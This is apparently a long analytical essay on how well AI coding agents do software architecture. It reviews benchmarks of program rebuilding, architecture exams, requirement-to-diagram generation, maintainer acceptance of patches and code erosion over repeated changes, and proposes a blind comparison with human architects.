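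Both benchmarks require a program to pass every test, which is a harsh standard. If an agent's program had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests, it would pass all of them only 46% of the time. At 99% per test, it would almost never succeed. The true penalty is smaller because real failures cluster, with one missing feature breaking many tests. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) reports the same effect in a benchmark of web products, where the three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. The scoring rule helps explain why perfect scores are rare, but it doesn't explain the gap between the benchmarks, because both use it and Opus 4.7 seldom reached even 95% on ProgramBench.

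The choice of programs may matter more. Yang and colleagues note that an early version of MirrorCode used four programs that its researchers had checked by hand and thought a human engineer could feasibly rebuild. ProgramBench has no such filter, and its tests can cover anything the original program does consistently, down to the eighth decimal place of a calculation. Its researchers argue that an agent can discover any behaviour by running the program, and their audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an undocumented command. But a behaviour can be discoverable in principle even if almost no one would think to look for it. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* reports duplicated tests, faulty environments, exploitable scoring and fairness problems in the original tasks, though Vetto has an interest in finding fault because it has built 50 replacements.

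Running Opus 4.7 on ProgramBench with two-thirds of the tests visible and a few hundred dollars for each task would settle the matter directly. Until someone does that, the 0% is best read as the result of agents working briefly and without feedback on programs that nobody had selected for being feasible, not as proof that agents can't build such programs.

### Could the models be remembering the source code?

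Almost all the programs in both benchmarks are open source, and models learn from public code, so an agent that rebuilds gotree may have been trained on its code. If the agent reproduced the original from memory, the result would be no evidence that it can design software, since it would have copied somebody else's structure along with the code.

Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs, and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results, but can't rule out that it contributed. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also rebuilt gotree in several languages. That makes word-for-word recall less plausible, but a model could still remember how the original was organised and translate it.

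To test more directly whether models relied on recall, Yang and colleagues forbade each agent to use the original program's language. If models depended on recall, all their scores should have dropped. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 did get noticeably worse, but the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the rest stayed about the same. The two Opus models may be relying partly on memory, or they may just be better at choosing a language when they are free to do so.

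Vetto adds that a model that has read a program's source code can't necessarily recall that code by watching what the program does. Vetto compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction fails to produce it in the other.

Memorisation is also a poor explanation for the difference between the benchmarks. The median ProgramBench program is almost eight years old, and more than 2,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub have bookmarked it. If seeing the source code were enough, agents should have done well on ProgramBench too.

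### What the agents' code looks like

Yang and colleagues also examined how the agents organised their code, which is the closest either benchmark comes to measuring architecture. To avoid comparing working programs with broken ones, they used only the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests. These runs covered 88 of the 200 programs.

The agents' code was shorter than the human originals, with a median of 1,173 lines against 3,068. Only 15% of the rebuilt programs were longer than the original, and those were mostly small tasks. The agents also used fewer files, with a median of 3 against 15, and 60% of their solutions had one to three. Programmers usually sort files into folders and subfolders that reflect the parts of the system. The agents' folders were less deeply nested than the original's in 67% of runs, and more deeply nested in only 2%.

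The same pattern holds inside the files. A function is a named block of code that does a particular job, and dividing a program into functions is the smallest-scale design decision a programmer makes. The agents wrote far fewer and longer functions than people had. The table gives medians for four models. The figures for the originals differ from model to model because each model did well on a different set of programs.

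| Model | Functions in the original | Functions in the model's version | Lines per function in the original | Lines per function in the model's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 | 26 |

This could be bad design. A program in one large file with a few long functions is usually harder to change, because a person altering one behaviour has to understand everything around it. But only tests with repeated changes can show whether agents' code becomes harder to extend.

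Writing less code in fewer files could also be sensible, since a thousand lines in three files isn't obviously worse than three thousand lines in fifteen. The human programs have a median of 22 contributors, and people who work on a program at the same time need separate files to avoid getting in one another's way. An agent working alone for an afternoon doesn't need them for that reason. It also wasn't told that anyone would maintain the code, and the tests don't measure structure. A human contractor with the same instructions might well have written one big file too. Yang and colleagues didn't give the task to any humans, so they could compare the agents' work only with programs that teams had years to write.

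Missing features also explain part of the difference in length. A program that passes 75% of the tests may lack much of what the original does, and the missing parts are likely to be the awkward ones that take the most code.

The agents' working habits are harder to excuse. GPT 5.4 typically wrote nearly all its code in a single step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed an existing file. Opus 4.7 wrote about two-thirds of its code in its largest single edit. Sonnet 4.6 worked more gradually, averaging 18 changes to existing files per run. Human designers learn about a problem while solving it and restructure their work accordingly, but an agent that writes everything at once is left with the first structure it thought of.

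The choice of language is the closest ProgramBench comes to directly testing an architectural decision, because it is hard to reverse and the agent makes it alone. Agents chose Python in 36% of runs, although nearly all the original programs are in Rust, Go, C or C++. When the researchers ruled out the original's language, the GPT models improved, so their own choices had slightly hurt their results. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may be unreliable at judging which language suits a task and their own abilities. The effect is small and inconsistent across models, but it is evidence of poor judgement on a decision that architects face.

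### A compiler and a port

Two larger projects have attracted more attention than either benchmark. In February 2026 Anthropic published Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described a port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

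Carlini chose the goal and set the agents to work on it. The agents then wrote the compiler almost entirely on their own, so they must have made most of the decisions about its internal structure. But they could draw on existing work. C has a published standard that defines what every valid program should do, and other C compilers exist to compare results with. Textbooks also describe the basic architecture, in which one part reads the source code, another improves it, and a third produces the machine instructions. An agent could correctly choose this structure just because it is the usual one, without considering any alternatives.

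The project shows that several agents can work on a program at once only if its parts are separate enough to work on independently. A team of agents therefore has the same reason as a team of people to divide up its code. ProgramBench couldn't show this because it used a single agent throughout, so its results may exaggerate agents' tendency to put code in one big file.

In the Bun port, people had made most of the architectural decisions years before the agents started work. Porting a program means rewriting it in another language while keeping its behaviour. The programmer can follow the original source code and keep its division into parts. This is close to the piece-by-piece translation that MirrorCode's designers tried to exclude by withholding the source code.

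A port like this does involve some structural decisions. Zig leaves it to the programmer to track which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory. Rust has strict rules about this, and its compiler normally refuses code that breaks them. Where the original passed data around freely, the new version may need a different arrangement, and the choice of arrangement affects the whole program. The supervising engineer could have set general rules but couldn't have checked every application of them, because reading 535,496 lines in 11 days would have meant getting through about 100 lines a minute for eight hours a day. The agents must therefore have settled many of the individual cases.

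Both projects are impressive engineering, and the Bun port is strong evidence that agents can carry out a huge job that somebody else has defined. The compiler is better evidence about architects, but even there the agents mainly needed to recognise a standard solution and stick to it. That takes skill, and an above-average architect also spends much of the time applying known solutions.

### What is left to design when the behaviour is given

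In a finished program, someone has already answered most of the questions an architect would have asked, such as which features to include, what to call the commands and what should happen when a user makes a mistake. According to Epoch AI, the original program, its documentation and the example tests together form a precise specification, and the agent decides how to satisfy it. The agent still makes real design decisions, but they are the ones that programmers already make.

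Yang and colleagues see more in the task. They compare running the original program to asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a certain command. This comparison is generous, because the program responds instantly and consistently, while a product manager may take time to answer, change their mind, or face disagreement from a colleague in sales.

Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks the most important result is that agents can learn how an unfamiliar system works by experimenting with it. This skill is useful to an architect, especially one who inherits an old, undocumented system. But agents apply it unevenly. In the gomplate run, the agent saw the information it needed and then lost track of it.

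Suppose an agent had to rebuild the stadium's ticket service. It could run the service as often as it liked, and it would find that any browser that connects gets a place in line. A perfect rebuild would reproduce this behavior, pass every hidden test, and let in the same bots. The agent would never have to decide whether to keep the line anonymous, because the original architect had already made that decision, which turned out to be the harmful one.

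ProgramBench also leaves out most quality attributes. It doesn't measure speed or memory use, and its researchers acknowledge that an agent's version could be orders of magnitude slower than the original and still pass. Tests of a program's output also can't show whether the agent weighed one quality against another.

Doing badly on a rebuild task is therefore more informative about design than doing well. An agent that can't organise a few thousand lines of code when the program's behaviour is fully known is unlikely to manage when it isn't. Success shows only that the agent can handle the easier case, and leaves the rest of the architect's job untested. MirrorCode shows that agents can rebuild many medium-sized programs, at least when they get feedback as they work.

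ViBench 2.0, which Replit uses to choose models for its coding platform, is closer to ordinary work because it doesn't give agents the finished program. Agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests, about 14 per product. A second agent then uses each finished product in a browser, as a customer would. An early decision that makes a later request harder to fulfil can now hurt the agent's results. Over three releases of one family of models, the share of fully working builds on the public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost of a build fell by more than half. However, Catasta modelled the products on widely used software, so an agent that guesses which features are coming next will often be right.

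## What tests of architectural knowledge and design show

Rebuilding a program tests design only indirectly, because the score depends on what the program does. Other researchers have tested architecture itself by giving models exam questions, asking them to draw designs from written requirements, and having them write decision records. Models do very well on the exam questions. Their designs are harder to assess, partly because different scoring methods give different results and almost nobody has given human architects the same tests.

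### An exam on architecture

*SAKE* (Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,154 multiple-choice questions written for the study. The questions fall into eight categories taken from two standard textbooks. Three cover design patterns, which are named solutions to recurring problems in structuring code. The other five cover quality attributes, architectural styles, ways of coping with growth, quantum computing, and "architectural solutions", meaning the measures that give a system a desired quality. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model answers with one letter, which a program checks against the answer key.

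The models scored between 89.31% and 94.23%. Claude Opus 4.6 got the top score after seeing five solved examples, and GPT 5.4 scored a tenth of a point lower. With 2,114 scored questions, chance could move a score of 94% by about a point either way, so the order of the leading models is unreliable.

The models scored lowest on architectural solutions, averaging 89.5% when they saw no examples, against 98.2% on quality attributes. They were slightly better at questions about what a quality such as availability is than at questions about how to achieve it. Quantum computing was the second-weakest category, at 90.3%, but when the models saw five solved examples, architectural styles became the second weakest, at 89.6%.

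Opus 4.6 also did worse on longer questions about architectural solutions, answering 94.9% of the shortest ones correctly and 87.8% of the longest. Santilli and colleagues think that longer scenarios make more of the wrong options look plausible. But the percentages imply only 39 short questions and 82 long ones, of which Opus 4.6 missed two and ten. The other models did about as badly on the long questions, so these may be hard, or a few of the answer keys may be debatable.

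One sample question describes a financial system that keeps every transaction as a separate event. Rebuilding the searchable copy of the data after a failure takes 14 hours, but the limit is two hours. The business won't allow any loss of history. One wrong option deletes old events and another overwrites them, so a careful reader can eliminate both from the question alone. The right answer is to save regular snapshots and rebuild the parts in parallel. In a real company, the architect might first have to find out that no history could be lost.

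The exam may also understate what the models can do, because Santilli and colleagues cut off each answer after a few words, which left no room for written reasoning. They didn't give the questions to any architects, so there is no human score to compare with 94%. Most architects would probably score lower, since about an eighth of the questions are about quantum computing. Santilli and colleagues treat a high score as a first filter that doesn't guarantee good design.

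### From requirements to a diagram

Drawing a design is closer to an architect's job. *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents R2ABench, a benchmark of 68 software projects, 17 from graduate courses and 51 from GitHub. The model receives a structured list of what the system must do, the qualities it needs, its technical constraints and the outside systems it deals with. The model then returns a diagram of components and the arrows between them in PlantUML, a text notation that software can turn into a picture.

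The scoring has three layers:

1. Software tries to draw the diagram. If it can't, the attempt fails.
2. A language model matches the components to those in a reference diagram from the original project, and a program then compares the arrows and the grouping.
3. The same language model rates the diagram from 1 to 5 on completeness, faithfulness to the evidence, architectural good sense, readability, and how easily a reader can trace each element to a requirement. It also counts the requirements that the diagram covers.

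Li and colleagues ran four models, each alone and in three scaffolds. Of the 1,088 diagrams, 866 passed the first layer. The 16 combinations found between 67% and 85% of the reference components, but did far worse on the arrows. The arrow score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of the model's arrows that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's arrows that the model drew. The best combination scored 0.18. Arrows that the reference lacks made up 39% of all structural errors. The diagrams covered 49% of the requirements that should shape the structure in the course projects and 58% in the GitHub projects.

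Li and colleagues examined 233 of the missing arrows by hand and found that the requirements gave no basis for inferring 28% of them. But counting only the arrows that a model could derive directly still left the overall score at about 0.11.

The reference diagrams may be a bigger problem. Those from the courses average 22.9 components and 8.8 arrows. Each arrow joins two components, so at least five components on an average diagram have no arrow. Some of the arrows counted as a model's inventions may be ones the students left out. A second human architect would probably also disagree with the reference about many arrows, but Li and colleagues didn't test this, so it is unclear how bad 0.18 is.

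The systems also rank differently on the second and third layers. Qwen3-Coder, in a scaffold called OpenHands, drew arrows that most closely matched the reference, but GPT-5 on its own got higher ratings on everything except readability. Li and colleagues conclude that resemblance to a reference is useful but insufficient evidence of quality.

### Scoring a decision by its words

Adnan and colleagues gathered five tasks from earlier studies for ArchBench:

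| Task | The model receives | It returns | Material | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision records | A design problem | The decision and its reasons | 1,000 documents | Similarity to the original text |
| Tracing | Architecture documents and a list of code files | The files that implement each part | 5 projects | Exact matches |
| Cloud functions | A specification and the surrounding code | A function that runs on demand | 10 functions | The project's own tests |
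| Small services | Requirements and the surrounding code | A complete service | 12 services | Tests, size and complexity |
| Services for connected devices | A task description | Code for the service | Reference programs | Similarity to the reference code |

The scores are on a public leaderboard. Three of the five tasks ask for code, so they mostly test building. Tracing helps anyone who maintains a system, but it involves finding an existing structure. Only the first task asks the model to make a decision, and its scoring is the weakest of the five.

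ROUGE-1, one of the measures for decision records, counts the words that two texts share, regardless of order. A score of 1 means the texts contain exactly the same words. Suppose the ticket company's architect recorded the decision in the first row of this table, and two models then worked on the same problem.

| Author | Decision | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Architect | The waiting room will check a signed pass, not the accounts database. | (reference) |
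| Model A | The waiting room will check the accounts database, not a signed pass. | 1.00 |
| Model B | Verify fans days beforehand and issue cryptographic tokens that admission servers validate locally. | 0.00 |

Model A gets a perfect score even though its design would overwhelm the accounts service in the first minute of the sale, while Model B agrees with the architect and scores zero. Measures that account for word order, such as BLEU, would lower Model A's score somewhat but still put it far ahead. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words in context, so it can score "token" and "pass" as similar. But Model A would probably still do well, because it discusses the same things as the architect in almost the same phrases.

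Real results show a milder version of the problem. In *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs*, Dhar, Kakran and colleagues (2025) used 4,344 decision records from open-source projects and asked models to supply the decision when given the context. Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough for modest hardware, got a BERTScore (a measure of similarity to the original text) of 0.834 after extra training on such records. GPT-5 got 0.812 without that training. Both scored 0.836 on how much of the original decision they captured. GPT-5 scored lower overall only because its answers included more that wasn't in the original. The originals are short, with a median of about 58 words, so a fuller explanation lowers the score even if it is better.

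Dhar and colleagues also collected human ratings when they compared two ways of using the same Qwen3 model. The first put two similar past decisions in the prompt, and the second, their own method DRAFT, added special training. The two methods had almost the same BERTScore, 0.847 for the first and 0.850 for DRAFT. But a senior architect with more than ten years' experience, who didn't know which method had produced which text, rated the first 4.21 out of 5 for architectural correctness and DRAFT 2.36. The most common complaint about DRAFT was that it left out the reasons for decisions.

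That is one architect's opinion of 14 decisions. Two less experienced raters saw little difference between the methods, and two of the researchers preferred DRAFT on a larger sample. This disagreement is a reason for caution about human ratings as well as metrics. Nobody rated the human decisions, because the raters saw them as the reference.

### A language model as the judge

A judge that evaluates meaning would detect that Model A had reversed the decision. It could also accept a good design that looks nothing like the reference, and it saves experts time. R2ABench needed over 4,000 ratings for its 866 usable diagrams, which would have taken experts weeks.

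The judge's scores only approximate those of human reviewers. Three reviewers independently scored 272 of the R2ABench diagrams, and the judge came within one point of their consensus 73% of the time, with an average error of 0.53 points. The 73% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because most of the average ratings lie between 2 and 4, so a judge that gave every diagram a 3 would also be within a point of the reviewers quite often.

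The judge was GPT-5.4-mini, and GPT-5 came first. Working on their own, GPT-5 averaged 3.29 across the five ratings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.10. The gap is about a third of the judge's typical error. Random errors mostly cancel out over many diagrams, but a consistent preference for one company's style would not. Li and colleagues cite the human reviews as a check on this, but they would need to report how far the judge's ratings differed from the reviewers' for each model, not just a single figure for overall agreement.

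A more basic problem is that a model judge needs the skill it is testing. If Greenblatt is right that models have trouble recognising their own poor choices, the judge may miss the anonymous waiting room for the same reason a model designed it.

### The comparison nobody has made

Nobody seems to have published a study in which architects and models work from the same brief and experts rate the results blind. The literature review *Software Architecture Meets LLMs* (2025) found only one controlled experiment among the studies it covered. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026) reports that evaluations in this field are often small. It cites a 2024 study in which models suggested relevant decisions but fell short of human performance. That study predates all the models discussed here.

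Albuquerque, Renan and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures*, came closest. They gave OpenAI's o3 model the requirements for two small systems, an online bookstore and a veterinary clinic, and asked it to divide each into services and identify which services communicate, once from the requirements alone and once with a worked example from another system. Six experts, each with at least five years' experience designing distributed systems, rated both versions alongside a human design, with the designs neutrally labelled and shown in random order.

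The experts preferred the model's design to the human one on nearly every measure when the model had seen the example. Its bookstore design averaged 4.75 out of 5 for correctness and 4.50 for plausibility. Without the example, plausibility fell to 2.00 for both systems. The design made without the example included 32 of the 38 connections in the human design but added 34 others, and one expert complained of "connecting everything with everything". R2ABench found the same tendency. A single example cut the extra connections to 14, so the fault may be fairly easy to correct.

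This doesn't show that o3 beat human architects at the same task, because software had reconstructed the human designs from the code of existing open-source projects, whose developers never saw the brief. The experts noticed that the human design for the clinic had no service for pets. Each system has only seven services, both may have been in o3's training data, and Albuquerque and colleagues ran each version only once. The averages are also odd, since six whole-number ratings can't average 4.75. Still, experts who didn't know that a 2025 model had produced the design found it respectable, which is evidence against the idea that models can't produce a sensible structure.

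*From Requirements to Architecture* (2024) set out a plan that includes having experts design for the same requirements as the model, to establish what an architect on a typical project can do.

### A test that would settle it

A convincing version would have to be much larger, and it would have to continue after the judges had voted. It could go like this:

1. The organisers write 75 briefs for systems of ordinary difficulty, such as the ticket service. For each one, somebody plays the customer, answering questions from a fixed list of facts but volunteering nothing. An architect or an AI system can learn about the bots only by asking.
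2. They recruit 60 architects from a wide range of employers and ask former colleagues how each compares with others in the job. Each architect designs for five briefs, which gives four human designs per brief. The AI system designs for all 75.
3. An editor puts every design into the same format and length, so that fluent writing counts for less.
4. Five experienced architects rank the five designs for each brief without knowing who made them.
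5. For 24 of the briefs, the same builders implement all five designs. They then make six changes to each system, which somebody chose in advance without seeing the designs. The organisers record the labour, computing costs and failures.

The number of comparisons needed depends on how small a difference the test should detect. If the AI system's design would beat a randomly chosen architect's 60% of the time, the organisers need about 194 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level. They would need 47 if it won 70% of the time, and 783 if it won 55% of the time. The plan above has 300 comparisons, more than 194, because those that share a brief or an architect aren't fully independent.

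Five raters per brief is a compromise. If two raters' rankings typically had a correlation of only 0.3, the average of five would have a reliability of about 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nine would raise it to 0.79. Having too few raters could also make a poor AI system look average, because every contestant wins about half the time if the panel can't tell good designs from bad ones. The colleagues' opinions provide a check on this, since the panel isn't measuring skill if the architects they admire don't win more often than the others.

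To count as above average, the AI system should win at least 57% of its comparisons with the architects, a threshold set above 50% to allow for chance. Its designs should also cost less than the median human design, including all six changes, on at least 18 of the 24 briefs. An average system would pass this cost test about once in 90 attempts. A stricter standard could require the system to win comparisons as often as the better half of the architects do against their colleagues. If it won the ranking but lost on cost, the cost result should decide, since employers pay that cost.

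The building stage requires building 120 systems and making 720 changes, which would once have been unaffordable. The $251 rebuild of gotree suggests that coding agents have made it affordable. An agent might follow a design more easily if the same model produced it, so the organisers should use agents from at least two companies and give some of the systems to human teams.

The test would not measure what an architect knows from years inside one company, because every participant would start with the same information. It would also be slow to organise. At two days per design, the architects' share of the work alone would take 600 working days. That would be a large expense for a university department but a small one for a company that sells coding agents.

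## Whether AI-written designs survive review and change

The building stage of such a test would show whether a design holds up once people have to work with it. Existing studies partly substitute for this stage. In one, maintainers judged agents' changes to real projects, and in another, agents repeatedly extended programs they had written themselves. Other researchers tracked agents' code in public projects for months after it was added. The results conflict, largely because the studies put agents in very different situations.

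### What maintainers turn down

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that users reported in open-source projects. For each problem, an agent writes a patch, a set of edits that should solve it, and an automatic grader runs tests on the result. In a working project, a patch also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the program. In a study METR published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. Nobody told the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

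The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although all of them had already gone into the program. METR attributes this partly to subjective standards, so it divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score would be 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points without it.

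Dividing by 68% assumes that overly strict reviewers reject the same proportion of good patches from agents as from people. It also assumes that the reviewers didn't recognise the old human patches, though METR acknowledges they may have. If they did, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too wide.

Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't fix the reported problem. Moving from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

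METR doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the maintainer objects. METR also thinks better prompting would probably solve many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better. Acceptance appeared to be improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence that acceptance improved more slowly.

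The human patches changed an average of about 17 lines, and a fix that small rarely includes a decision that is hard to reverse. METR's result is therefore better evidence of whether agents fit their work into an existing structure than of whether they could design one. Lattner's story of the bug fix that put code in the wrong place is also about fitting work into an existing structure.

### Making agents live with their own decisions

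To study the effects of early decisions, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, gave agents 36 programming problems that arrive in instalments. There are 196 instalments in all, which they call checkpoints. One problem asks for a tool that searches source code, and its requirements grow like this:

1. Search Python files for exact text or simple patterns.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
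3. Find code by its grammatical structure instead of its text.
4. Add rules that select matches and repair them automatically.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

The requirements specify only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the structure. An agent that builds its first version around Python will have a lot to rewrite at the second and fifth checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new requirements and its own earlier files, but not its earlier conversation. It never sees the tests.

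None of the 15 models completed a single problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. To pass a checkpoint, a program must satisfy all the new tests and all those from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make it fail every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only the new tests counted, and 66.8% when only the tests of behaviour explicitly mentioned in the requirements counted. Orlanski and colleagues also excluded any problem that a leading agent could solve in one go, which makes the low scores less surprising.

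They tracked the quality of the code separately from its correctness. Structural erosion, the concentration of complexity in a few parts of a codebase as it is extended, gets a score between 0 and 1:

1. For each function, count the independent paths through it. Programmers call this number its cyclomatic complexity. A function with no branches has one path, and each simple "if" adds another.
2. Multiply the complexity by the square root of the number of lines. This gives the function's "mass".
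3. Add up the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, and divide by the mass of the whole program.

Suppose the code that admits fans to the ticket sale has three functions. The largest has a complexity of 8 and 36 lines, so its mass is 8 × √36, or 48. The other two each have a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, which gives each a mass of 16. No function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 0. The promoters then ask for verified fans, presales and group bookings, and an agent adds all three to the largest function, which grows to a complexity of 20 and 100 lines. That function now has 200 of the program's total mass of 232, so erosion is 0.86. If the agent had written a small new function for each request, the program could have behaved identically with an erosion of 0. The cut-off is crude, because raising a function's complexity from 10 to 11 makes its entire mass count towards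 erosion.

Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing. A line that does both counts once. If 300 lines of a 1,000-line program match a pattern and 250 are duplicates, with 100 lines in both groups, verbosity is 0.45.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 at the first checkpoint to 23.7 at the last. In one run, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The model wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options, where a competent programmer would have written one helper function for all seven.

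Orlanski and colleagues made the same measurements on 473 Python projects by people, sampling up to 30 points in each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

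The growth rates are the weakest part of this comparison. A step for an agent is a batch of new features, while a step for a human project is the interval between two randomly chosen changes, which could be large or trivial. The verbosity scores also favour people somewhat, because Orlanski and colleagues wrote many of the 137 patterns after seeing how agents waste lines. The difference in average erosion is harder to dismiss. It doesn't seem to arise because the human projects are famous and have many reviewers, since hobby projects with fewer than 100 bookmarks on GitHub averaged 0.33, slightly better than the 0.37 of the most popular ones.

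### Asking for better code

If agents write sloppy code because nobody told them not to, the remedy is cheap. Orlanski and colleagues tried two sets of instructions on three OpenAI models. One listed bad habits to avoid, and the other required a written plan before any code. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

| Instructions | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
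| Just solve the problem | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| Avoid the listed habits | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| Plan first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

The code started much cleaner but then generally got worse at about the same rate as before. Across the experiments, quality fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4, when given the list of bad habits, finished with better code than it started with.

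Orlanski and colleagues didn't test why the instructions failed to slow the decay, but the benchmark's design suggests a reason. An agent can avoid wordiness when reminded, but decay begins when a new requirement doesn't fit a structure the agent chose before it knew about that requirement. A request for tidy code gives the agent no information about what the customer will want next. The agent can either rework the structure, which takes effort and may break working features, or add another branch to an existing function. Adding a branch is usually the easier way to finish the current checkpoint. The agent receives no quality score, and it won't remember the decision when the next request comes.

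The table also shows that GPT-5.5 passed fewer checkpoints overall when its code had less than half the erosion. If eroded code is harder to extend, the cleaner versions should have passed more of the later checkpoints. Perhaps programs with three to eight rounds of changes are too small for erosion to do much damage, or perhaps agents handle a 240-line function better than people do. The instructions may also have made the model worse at getting the behaviour right, and so hidden any benefit of cleaner code. Until someone shows that eroded programs are harder for agents to change, the erosion figures can be treated as a warning about maintenance costs but not as a measurement of them.

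### Building to someone else's design

An architect often leaves the coding to others, who have to follow the design. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) tested whether AI agents can follow a design when they write the code. They wrote 80 versions of one task, building the server for a simple site where people publish and comment on articles. Every version required the same behaviour and used the same 291 checks, and only the rules about the server's structure varied.

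The loosest version specified only a web framework (a library for handling web requests). Stricter versions added up to three more rules. One divided the code into four layers and fixed which layers could depend on which. Another named a database. The third required the agent to access the database through a particular object-relational mapper, a type of library, instead of writing its own queries.

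Dente and colleagues report that eight combinations of model and scaffold passed more than half the checks in the loosest version, but lost an average of 30 points with all the rules in place. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites this drop as 27 points.

The results for individual rules are less clear evidence that agents can't follow an architecture. Dente and colleagues tested four of the combinations on a smaller set of tasks that added the rules one at a time in the same order. The table gives the percentage of checks passed.

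| Model and scaffold | Framework only | Layers added | Database added | Mapper added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, minimal scaffold | 88.6 | 92.5 | 66.8 | 58.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, fuller scaffold | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5, minimal scaffold | 85.4 | 70.9 | 62.9 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2, minimal scaffold | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 |

On average, the layering rule lowered scores by about 10 points, the database rule by 16 and the mapper rule by 1. The layering rule is the most architectural of the three, and MiniMax-M2.5 did slightly better with it than without. The database rule concerns structure too, but it also adds work that can go wrong in any structure, and Dente and colleagues trace about 45% of the agents' logic errors to the code that handles data. Each figure comes from only 12 runs, which may be why GPT-5.2 appears to regain 21 points after receiving one more rule.

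Agents seem to follow a design better when a program can check whether they did. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study called CodeSpec, which compared architecture written as text with automatic checks on which parts exist, how they relate and how data moves between them. On complex tasks, the models' pass rate was 71.8% with the checks and 43.8% with the text. Greenblatt's argument predicts this, because the checks make following a design an easily checked task, though somebody still has to choose the design.

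Most projects that give agents architectural rules write them in prose, in a context file that the agent loads at the start of every session. Ghimire and Damian examined 3,602 of these files and found them generally accurate about where things are. They estimate that 2.2% of the references to folders and files in them were real errors, compared with 3.5% in the introductory documents that projects write for people.

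Rules about which parts of the code may use which others were less reliable. Of the 184 that Ghimire and Damian could test, the code already violated 33 on the day they were written down, usually because of older code, and it kept violating nearly all of those. An agent in such a project might read that browser code must never use server code, then find browser code that does. If the agent copies the existing pattern, a reviewer may blame it for a problem that people created.

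Ghimire and Damian also checked 7,480 later changes to code that the rules covered. Of the changes with visible traces of an agent, 0.29% broke a rule, compared with 0.16% of other changes. There were only 14 violations in total, too few to tell whether agents break rules more often. Violations were rare in both groups, so the large failures in Dente and colleagues' experiment don't seem to have an obvious counterpart in everyday changes to existing projects.

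### Whether stronger models write worse structure

Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) conclude in *AI-Generated Smells* that more capable models write more bloated and more tightly coupled code. Parts of a program are tightly coupled when a change to one tends to force changes in others. Their measure is the code smell, a feature of working code that often suggests it will be hard to change, such as a very long function or two parts that depend on each other.

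Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, five models solved 90 programming-contest problems in Python, and a scanning tool counted the smells in their solutions and in one human solution to each problem. In the second, MetaGPT, a system in which several agents take roles such as architect, engineer and tester, wrote whole programs from product requirements. More detailed prompts didn't reduce the smells, and programs that ran were as likely to have structural flaws as programs that failed. Zhu and colleagues describe a "Modular Mirage", in which agents divide the code into separate files without making each file a coherent part.

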